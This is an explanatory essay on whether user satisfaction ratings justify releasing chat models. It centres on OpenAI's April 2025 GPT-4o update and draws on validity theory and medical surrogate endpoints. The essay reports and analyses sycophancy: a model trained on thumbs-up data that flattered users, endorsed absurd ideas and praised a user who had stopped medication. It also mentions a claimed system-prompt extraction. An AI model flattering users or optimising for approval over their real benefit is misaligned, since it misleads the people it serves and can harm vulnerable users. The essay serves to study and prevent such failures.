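# Whether user satisfaction ratings are valid release criteria for chat assistants

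## How do user ratings enter the decision to release a chat model?

A chat assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known; others include Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI. Each runs on a large language model, which its developer changes often. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's GPT-4o model received five major updates in its first year. Before each change, the developer has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one, based partly on how much users like it. A satisfaction rating is any measure of how much users like a model or its answers, such as a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers or a survey reply. A release criterion is a measured condition that a model must meet before the developer offers it to users.

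### Two jobs for one rating

Developers train a chat assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and picks up grammar, facts and styles of writing. It can then continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example answers written by people or earlier models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

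These scores are reward signals, and a developer usually combines several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The signals' relative weights determine which answer scores highest when they disagree.

People can't score every answer a model writes in training, so developers train a second model to predict the scores. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, a preference model, which imitates human preferences and supplies the reward. Textbook versions learn from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. But a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so a reward model for thumbs data has to learn from answers rated one at a time, as the AI researcher Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*.

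Once training is over, the developer uses ratings to learn whether users like the finished candidate more than the model in service. At this stage, ratings inform the release decision and no longer change the model.

Engineers at Meta used one user rating both to train and to evaluate chat models. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether a Meta AI user would put a heart emoji on an answer, and used its predictions as a reward signal. They also used the predictions for offline evaluation, which tests a model on fixed or simulated prompts without live users. They scored ten model versions on the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried those versions. They therefore proposed holding back any version whose score fell, alongside separate checks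 on helpfulness, factuality and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts. A model trained that way may learn to raise its heart score without improving in other respects, so a high score is weaker evidence of its other qualities.

### What each measure records

The user who asked a question can rate the answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They usually do so within moments of reading it, before acting on it. For example, a user might approve of an answer about tax before filing the return. Developers can calculate thumbs-up as a share of all ratings or as a share of all answers, including the many that nobody rated. These two rates are easy to confuse.

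In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Because the same person judges both, differences in how leniently people rate don't affect the result. The choice doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was, or whether both were poor. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing models, warns that longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win over concise or cautious ones with equally good information. Faster answers may also have an advantage, and some voters may not read both answers.

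Surveys after a chat can make finer distinctions than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, such as between enjoyment and helpfulness. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants rated their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale, including that they had enjoyed the conversation, that the chatbot was helpful overall, and that it had given a balanced and objective perspective. But surveys still collect impressions, and a user who has never heard the other side of an argument will find it hard to notice that the chatbot left it out.

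Return visits are a different kind of evidence. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) defines the return rate as the share of users who come back after their first visit. Han and colleagues count users as retained if they are active between 8 and 14 days after their first active day. Both measure use. People come back to a tool because their employer pays for it, because their old conversations are stored there, or because they have another deadline. A person whose single question got a complete answer may have no reason to return.

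Published studies have found only a modest link between how much users like an assistant and whether they return. In the Meta data, a first-day thumbs-up ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of retention, after adjustment for factors such as the number of first-day prompts. That corresponds to about a 51% chance of returning instead of 50%. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) estimated the mood of 372 Google developers from the wording of their messages to an internal coding assistant. Their mood over four weeks correlated at only 0.15 with whether they used the tool in the next four. Return visits may still be a useful measure of whether people use a product, but they are a poor substitute for asking users what they thought of an answer.

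### Few people rate, and they choose themselves

In the Google study, users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations had a rating. Haddad and colleagues found thumbs ratings on fewer than 2% of their research assistant's reports, and at Meta about 0.1% of messages received a heart. Google's and Haddad's tools serve specialists at work, so the rate may differ for a general assistant, but there is no evidence here that users rate more than a small fraction of their interactions.

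The sample of ratings is small and, more seriously, not random. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, argue that people rate when something delighted them or, far more often, when something broke. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because whether a rating exists depends on what it would measure. Satisfied users may leave without giving feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and gives this as the reason. *Working with AI* (2025), which used thumbs data from Microsoft's Copilot, cautions that people who do some kinds of task may also rate more harshly than people who do others.

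Ratings can understate satisfaction when dissatisfied users are more likely to rate. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80,000 of its 100,000 users. If one in 200 satisfied users clicks thumbs-up and one in 50 dissatisfied users clicks thumbs-down, the developer receives 400 of each. The approval rate is then 50%, although 80% of users are satisfied.

Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, cite a real deployment with a gap of about that size, where raw feedback put quality at 34% and a corrected estimate put it at 83%. The case comes from their own earlier filing, and their newer test of the correction method used simulated bias, so it illustrates a possible gap rather than a typical one. Complaints also don't always dominate. Sharma and colleagues found that 79.8% of ratings were positive in a sample of 563,612 rated interactions with Claude. Users may have been mostly contented, or contented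 users may have been more likely to leave ratings than annoyed ones, and the percentage alone is not enough to tell which.

### How an A/B test compares two models

Comparing two models under the same conditions reduces much of this problem. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares their ratings and behaviour. Random assignment should make the two groups alike, on average, in their tasks, moods and willingness to click a rating. If the ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the model.

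Take an invented case. A developer gives the old model to 100,000 users and the new one to another 100,000. In each group 2% of users leave one rating, which makes 2,000 ratings per model. The old model gets 1,600 thumbs-up (80%) and the new one 1,660 (83%). The observed gain is 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval around it is

0.03 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 2,000) = 0.03 ± 0.024,

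or roughly 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the developer repeated the test many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Zero lies outside this one, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The relevant sample size is the 2,000 ratings and not the 100,000 users. With 500 ratings per model and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −1.8 to +7.8 points, and the new model might be no better or even slightly worse.

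Real tests can rest on very small differences. In a test by Han and colleagues with a million prompts per version, the model with moderate training on hearts raised the share of answers that received a heart from 0.1% to 0.1097%. That is a relative gain of 9.7%, or 97 extra hearts per million answers, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 187.

Random assignment cancels self-selection bias only if the new model doesn't change people's rating habits. In the earlier example, the assistant satisfies 80,000 of 100,000 users, and one in 200 of those satisfied users clicks thumbs-up. If a new version with a warmer tone satisfies the same number but prompts one in 150 of them to click, thumbs-up rise from 400 to 533 while thumbs-down stay at 400. Approval then rises from 50% to 57%, even though the new version serves nobody better.

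### From a test result to a decision

Developers consider user ratings together with other evidence. In May 2025, OpenAI described four groups of checks that it ran before a launch. Offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". The company also ran safety evaluations and, finally, a small A/B test, in which it looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Lambert considers these checks standard practice in the industry and estimates that there are hundreds of separate signals.

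When a developer uses many signals, the release decision depends a good deal on the role each one has. A measure can be a requirement, so that the developer releases the model only on positive evidence that it meets the condition, and inconclusive data count as failure. It can be a veto, so that the developer releases the model unless the measure shows clear harm, and inconclusive data count as a pass. Or it can have no threshold and be one of many things the decision-makers consider.

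*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) presents a formal decision rule that includes two kinds of test. "Guardrail" metrics must pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a tolerated margin. Deterioration tests check for significant declines, and finding one counts against release.

In the invented result with 500 ratings per model, the interval for the change in approval includes zero. A rule requiring a demonstrable rise in approval would therefore stop the launch, while a rule blocking only a demonstrable fall would allow it. At OpenAI, as of May 2025, safety evaluations could block a launch, while tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception were used more to track progress. It therefore matters whether a company's ratings and tests can block a launch, not just whether it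 uses them. A favourable rating that only informs the decision can still settle it if no measure that can block the launch gives a bad result, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### When the agreeable answer is not the useful one

OpenAI withdrew that update within days because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This fault is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case warrants. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* ties the term to the pursuit of human approval, which makes it relevant to user ratings. Besides flattering users, the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI.

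Sycophancy is a tendency, across many answers, towards unwarranted agreement, which means endorsing a claim, an action or a self-assessment that should be corrected or qualified. Suppose a man promised to help a friend move house, forgot, and left her waiting for two hours. She is now short with him. He tells an assistant that he has had an exhausting week and asks whether she is overreacting. The assistant could agree with him by saying that he has a lot on his plate and a real friend would understand. It would be more useful to acknowledge that his week was hard, point out that she was left alone with a van and a deadline, and suggest that he apologise.

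The user may well give the agreeable answer a thumbs-up, and if he does, the rating honestly reflects how he felt on reading it. The answer's effect on the friendship comes later and involves his friend, who never sees the rating button. Agreeing with him is sometimes right. If he had cancelled a week ahead and his friend had misread the message, it would be accurate to tell him he had done nothing wrong, and that answer would deserve a thumbs-up, but the rating would look the same as in the first case.

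Can satisfaction ratings justify releasing a chat model when the answers users like may leave them with worse judgement or less willing to repair a quarrel? This is a question about validity, the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Here, the score is used to decide whether to release a model to a great many people. How often the answers users like differ from those that serve them well, whether users reward agreement they should not get, and whether any harm follows are empirical questions. Agreeable advice may be mostly harmless, and people may tire of too much of it.

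## What happened when user approval decided a ChatGPT launch?

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually well-documented case of a company releasing a model because users liked it. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May, a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times in November, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch.

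### What went into the update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. One change was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

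The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The change in weight alone makes training push the model towards flattery.

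Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the cause with more certainty than OpenAI does. They report that staff examined the update afterwards and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI says only that several changes may have contributed, and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Georgetown Law cites an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Neither main account includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

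### What the checks showed

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests on those, and a version known internally as HH stood out. OpenAI's post-mortem describes the checks the company ran before a launch but doesn't mention HH or any rival candidates.

| Check | What OpenAI states | What Hill and Valentino-DeVries report |
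|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Results generally looked good, especially on behaviour. No deployment test tracked sycophancy. | The finalists had the highest intelligence scores. |
| Safety evaluations | The blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI gives no separate result for this update. | The finalists had the highest safety scores. |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the model was slightly off. Some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. | The Model Behavior team said HH felt off, and staff discussed its sycophancy. |
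| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. |

The accounts differ most on the expert testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o but says that it wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding. In that case, some staff had correctly identified the fault, but the review process didn't require anyone to act on it.

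The claim about daily returns comes from four employees. OpenAI gives no usage figures for this test. Neither account includes the number of participants, the length of the test or the size of HH's lead.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

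### The launch and the rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved intelligence and personality. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT suggested putting $30,000 into a joke business selling excrement on a stick. In a more serious case cited by Georgetown Law, a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. VentureBeat reports that a user in one such exchange was only pretending to have delusions, but a user who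 really had them could have received the same answer.

On Sunday 27 April, Altman called the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports the wording a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted. The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

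New instructions could reduce the flattery quickly but did not change the trained model. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. Free users got it first, and paying users got it on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version from late March, and report that it was sycophantic too, which fits Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates. They write that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most conspicuous flattery, but the restored model was probably still sycophantic.

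### Which inference failed?

The case for launching was that people in the A/B test responded better to the new model, so users preferred it, so it was better for them, so it should replace the old one. Neither account suggests that OpenAI miscounted the responses. The step from preference to benefit was the weakest because no check measured benefit separately. Ratings and daily returns can rise with flattery as well as with usefulness, and HH's tendency to prolong conversations could have brought people back by itself.

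OpenAI's executives treat return visits as evidence of value. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on OpenAI's podcast in July 2025 that the company doesn't optimise for time spent, but that a user coming back three months later shows it did something right. A three-month return is better evidence than a next-day return because the user has had time to act on the advice and see the result. But HH's reported advantage was in daily returns, over a test that must have been fairly short.

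The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs data and then used thumbs data to evaluate it, which makes a good score weaker evidence, as with Meta's hearts. Picking the best-liked of several candidates makes this worse because it favours whatever raises approval, including flattery.

OpenAI was also too reassured by good results on its offline evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. The risk was already known. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, included a rule against sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. Such a test might still have missed the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what the tests would have shown if the company had run them.

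A example with invented numbers shows how much evidence A/B tests and expert testers could have given OpenAI. If one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and 80% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones win their A/B tests, a win raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to about 11%, so it is almost no evidence. In this example, expert testers also object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones. If test results and objections are independent within each group, an objection after an A/B win raises the probability to about 34%, which would be reason enough to delay the launch and investigate.

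The result depends heavily on how often testers object to sound models. If they object to half of them, the probability rises only to about 13%. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' doubts turn out to be unfounded, and Lambert notes that slightly odd models are common and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. He thinks researchers naturally trust measurements over a gut feeling, and that having so many makes it easy to believe they cover everything. The decision was more understandable than it looks in hindsight, but OpenAI could have delayed the launch briefly to ask the testers what felt off and write a test for it.

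### Why did the public object to a model that test users liked?

The users who complained about the flattery may not have been typical. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the same podcast that only a small fraction of "power users" flagged the problem and that not many general users noticed it, though he gave no figures. If he is right, the backlash doesn't show that the A/B test was wrong or that most users dislike flattery. For example, if approval rises by 2 percentage points among 90% of users and falls by 10 points among the rest, the average still rises by 0.8 points, and a company that looks only at the average will see an improvement.

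VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said some users found the new personality creative and even inspiring, especially for brainstorming and design. Lambert says the update may have been a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, an average rating over all conversations would have been accurate but of little use for deciding whether the model was safe to consult about a marriage or a medication.

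Flattery is also harder to recognise in one answer than in many. When Goldman asked ChatGPT for feedback on outline ideas, it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer". She admits the praise felt good until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. A thumbs-up on the first answer would have recorded her pleasure but not her later doubt. Once the model was public, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too. Some tested it with absurd proposals, which ordinary participants in an A/B test have little reason to do.

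The public reaction therefore gave OpenAI information that the A/B test had not. The company says it spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, before concluding that the model wasn't behaving as it should. User feedback can help detect a fault, at least when the fault is obvious.

Relying on a backlash as a safeguard would be risky. This one came after the model had reached the public, and it was a reaction to clumsy flattery. VentureBeat reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. Neither main account describes a similar outcry over GG, although Altman's remark implies that it had the same fault to some degree. The backlash was also mostly about tone. The complaints are good evidence that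 many vocal users found the model irritating, but they don't measure how many people it misled or show whether those people would have complained.

### What did OpenAI promise?

In its first statement, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but a user who never learns that ChatGPT's advice was bad may stay satisfied for months. Some users later complained that they had lost a friend when a less validating model replaced GPT-4o.

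The post-mortem of 2 May went further. OpenAI committed itself to:

- approving model behaviour explicitly before each launch, with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block it;
- blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good;
- adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process;
- giving more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
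- adding, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback;
- improving its offline evaluations and A/B experiments, and testing more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announcing even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations.

The second commitment matters most for satisfaction ratings, because it turns doubts like those of the April testers into a possible veto.

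OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, or who decides when testers disagree. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, would let the expert testers veto a launch unless someone changed their minds. He points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs data as a reward signal. He would use such data only for assessment, and he quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. If OpenAI continues this training, its new checks will have to catch sycophancy that the training may be strengthening.

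OpenAI also still had commercial reasons to want users to return. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Turley told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

Outsiders could do little to check whether OpenAI had turned its promises into permanent tests. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

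## What would make a rating a valid basis for release?

The people in OpenAI's A/B test probably preferred the April 2025 update to the old model. Their ratings were accurate in that sense but still poor grounds for launching it. Psychologists and education researchers who design tests have long faced the same problem. A score that measures one thing well can still mislead people who use it to decide something else.

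### Validity depends on the use

A written driving test is a sensible way to check whether someone knows the road signs, but a bad way to decide whether they can safely drive alone, so it makes little sense to call the test itself valid or invalid. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American guidelines, also tie validity to the proposed use of a score, as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021).

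In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) argued that the meaning people give to a score and the actions they base on it must be valid. He counted ratings as scores and included scores for objects and institutions as well as people, so his principles apply to a chat model's approval rate.

Messick described two main threats to validity. A measure can leave out part of what it is supposed to capture, as a thumbs-up leaves out what happens once the user acts on the answer. A measure can also pick up things unrelated to its target. For example, a badly written exam question may contain a clue that lets students answer correctly without knowing the subject, which inflates their marks. Flattery can likewise inflate a satisfaction rating that a developer reads as a measure of usefulness.

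He also wanted anyone judging validity to look at the consequences of using a score, and he separated two sources of harm. One is faulty measurement, as when a developer mistakes users' liking for a model for evidence that it is useful, and so releases a worse model. The other is policy. If a developer openly wants to release whatever people enjoy most, and measures enjoyment correctly, better measurement won't fix any harm that results.

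Cizek rejects such a broad definition. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that the word "validity" has mixed up two separate concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. On his view, OpenAI's ratings could have been a good measure of how much people liked the model, but the decision to launch would still have needed its own defence. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, because under either definition, evidence that people liked a model doesn't establish that releasing it was right.

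*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) concludes that construct validity, meaning whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure, has received little attention in AI evaluation. It cites work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that measures of fairness in AI systems routinely capture something other than their stated target.

### From a better rating to a release

The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed a way to check whether a score supports a decision. Those who want to use the score write out every inference between the observation and the decision, along with the assumption behind each one. They then ask whether any inference is missing and whether the assumptions are plausible. A use that depends on a doubtful assumption isn't valid, even if the other assumptions are well supported.

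For a chat model that wins its A/B test, the chain looks roughly like this:

| Inference | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The new model got more thumbs-up, so people in the test liked it more. | The new model didn't change who bothers to rate. | A warmer tone prompts more contented users to click. |
| People in the test liked it more, so users in general will. | The test covered the people, tasks and length of use that the model will meet after release. | Users tire of the flattery after a month. |
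| Users will like it more, so it will serve them better. | Whatever makes the answers more likeable also makes them better for the user. | The new model agrees with users who are wrong. |
| It will serve users better, so it is better overall. | No small group of users, and nobody outside the chat, suffers serious harm. | Most users gain a little, but a few stop taking medication they need. |
| It is better overall, so the developer should release it. | No other check gives a reason to stop, and the gain is worth the risk of being wrong. | A safety evaluation finds a fault that users couldn't see. |

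A well-run A/B test supports the first inference well, and a longer test with a wider mix of users supports the second. More ratings don't help with the third. Going from 2,000 ratings per model to two million would narrow the confidence interval around the difference in liking, but it wouldn't show whether the liked answers were good for anyone. A million people in the position of the man who left his friend waiting with a van might all prefer to hear that she is overreacting, and the developer would still need other evidence to know whether that answer helped them.

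A developer doesn't have to prove every link with a long trial before every update. According to Messick, validity requires a compelling argument from the available evidence, and no single form of evidence is mandatory. If users of a coding assistant prefer a new model's answers and its code also passes more tests, the third inference is fairly well supported for coding. A preference for the model's answers to questions about users' marriages would need different support. Modest claims also need less support than ambitious ones, so evidence too weak to justify a launch can be enough to justify investigating a fall in ratings.

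Evidence about the third link can also go out of date. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies ideas from economic surveys to the evaluation of language models. These surveys ask people what they would pay for things such as cleaner water, and economists check them by comparing the stated amounts with real payments. For language models, the paper adds a check of whether results are stable from one model version to the next. Both checks make sense for user ratings. A developer could compare ratings with outcomes for the users who gave them, and would have to repeat the comparison when the model changed, because users may like a new version for different reasons.

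### Satisfaction as a surrogate outcome

Medical researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they use a surrogate outcome, an easily measured substitute. A trial of a blood pressure drug, for example, may need years to show fewer strokes but only weeks to show lower blood pressure. Satisfaction ratings appeal to chat developers for the same reason. A user can give a thumbs-up almost at once, but it may take months to see whether the assistant's advice helped repair a friendship.

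The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous case of a surrogate measure failing. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and doctors knew that these patients were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had tested whether suppression improved survival, but they were too small to be conclusive, according to Wiki Journal Club. CAST set out to properly test the hypothesis that suppressing the extra beats would reduce deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, as Pratt and Moye describe in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*.

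The design favored the drugs because the trial compared them with placebo only in patients whose surrogate had already improved substantially. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial*, doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient to find those in whom at least one drug suppressed the abnormal beats by 80–90%. They then randomly assigned those patients to a drug or a placebo.

The organisers stopped these two drug arms early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

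The abstract of *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) also reports no difference between the groups in non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks, and describes the mechanism behind the deaths as unknown. A doctor who watched a patient's heart trace and asked about side effects would have had little reason to stop the drug.

Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and the surrogate is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment's overall effect is harmful. The first two conditions don't establish whether changing the surrogate in this particular way also changes the outcome, even though each looks like a reason to trust the treatment.

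In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice tried to define when a surrogate can be trusted. *Informed decision-making* quotes his definition, which says in effect that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. His main condition is that the surrogate captures everything about the treatment that matters for the outcome. Prentice wrote it in terms of the rate at which patients reach an event such as death. A simplified version for chat models, where E stands for an average, is

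E(benefit | rating, model version) = E(benefit | rating).

To be a valid basis for release, a rating must predict how much an answer helped, and knowing which model wrote the answer must not improve that prediction. A thumbs-up for the new model must therefore indicate as much benefit as a thumbs-up for the old one. A change in ratings must also come with a change in average benefit.

Even if liked answers are better than disliked ones, that isn't enough to make a rating a valid basis for release, because approval can rise while the share of good answers falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the old model's answers, and that 90% of the liked answers and 40% of the disliked ones are good for the user. Overall, 80% of answers are good (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40). The new model gets 83% thumbs-up, but some of those come from flattery, so only 85% of its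 liked answers are good, while the figure for disliked answers is still 40%. Now about 77% of all answers are good (0.83 × 0.85 + 0.17 × 0.40). Approval has risen by 3 points, but the share of good answers has fallen by nearly 3.

Prentice's condition is useful in theory but hard to meet in practice. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Even when a dataset meets the criteria, that doesn't prove the surrogate is valid. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that a common cause can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, people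 who come to a chat assistant in a good mood with an easy problem may rate it generously and also do well afterwards, whatever it tells them. Their ratings would then predict a benefit that the assistant's answers didn't cause.

It is therefore unrealistic to require a satisfaction rating to be a perfect surrogate for benefit. A more realistic requirement is evidence that the kinds of changes a developer is likely to make move ratings and benefit in the same direction. Meta's engineers made such a comparison for heart emojis, and a developer would need to make one with a measure of benefit in place of hearts.

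### When ratings and benefit move apart

A simple model makes the problem easier to reason about. Suppose a new version differs from the old one in only two ways. Let Q be the change in how useful its answers are, and A the change in unwarranted agreement, both measured on the same scale. Suppose also that users reward both, but that unwarranted agreement does harm:

change in rating = Q + 0.5A

change in benefit = Q − 0.8A

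If the new version is slightly more useful (Q = 0.1) and much more agreeable (A = 0.4), its rating rises by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and two-thirds of that increase comes from agreement. Its benefit changes by 0.1 − 0.32 = −0.22. The developer sees a clear improvement even though users are worse off.

For any positive Q, benefit falls when 0.8A exceeds Q, or equivalently when A exceeds 1.25Q. Below that point, the new version is still better than the old one despite its extra flattery, so choosing between them by rating leads to the right decision, though the rating exaggerates the improvement.

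Ratings can also fall when a model improves. Suppose a developer makes the assistant slightly more useful and much less inclined to agree with mistakes, so that Q = 0.1 and A = −0.3. The rating falls by 0.05 even though the benefit rises by 0.34, so a rule that required ratings to go up would block this version.

The weights of 0.5 and 0.8 are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If unwarranted agreement does little harm and its weight is 0.2 instead of 0.8, the first version above is a small improvement (0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02) and releasing it would be reasonable. Estimating how harmful agreeable advice is, and how much users reward it, requires experiments.

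In the model, ratings can catch the fault only if users mark down flattery. If users merely ignore it, so that agreement has a weight of zero, the first version's rating still rises by 0.1 because of its added usefulness, while its benefit falls by 0.22. If the weight were −0.5, the rating would fall by 0.1, which would warn the developer.

The model leaves a lot out. The weights probably differ between questions about code and questions about a quarrel, and between one user and another. A developer's past experience may also be a poor guide to whether ratings track benefit. If earlier versions differed mostly in usefulness, ratings and benefit would always have moved together, but they could stop doing so once training on ratings made the assistant agree with users more.

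### What happened when hospitals used satisfaction scores?

Doctors and teachers received satisfaction ratings long before chat assistants existed, and researchers have compared those ratings with patients' health and students' learning. American health plans have to report patient satisfaction publicly, and they use surveys to evaluate doctors and set part of their pay.

The best-known warning is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which used a national survey of 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year. Four questions covered whether the doctor listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and a fifth asked for an overall rating of care from 0 to 10. *The Cost of Satisfaction* then compared what happened to the most and least satisfied quarters of patients, adjusting for age, income, insurance, illness and earlier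 use of care.

In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission, 8.8% higher total costs and 9.1% higher spending on prescription drugs. Among the 36,428 patients with death records, who were followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

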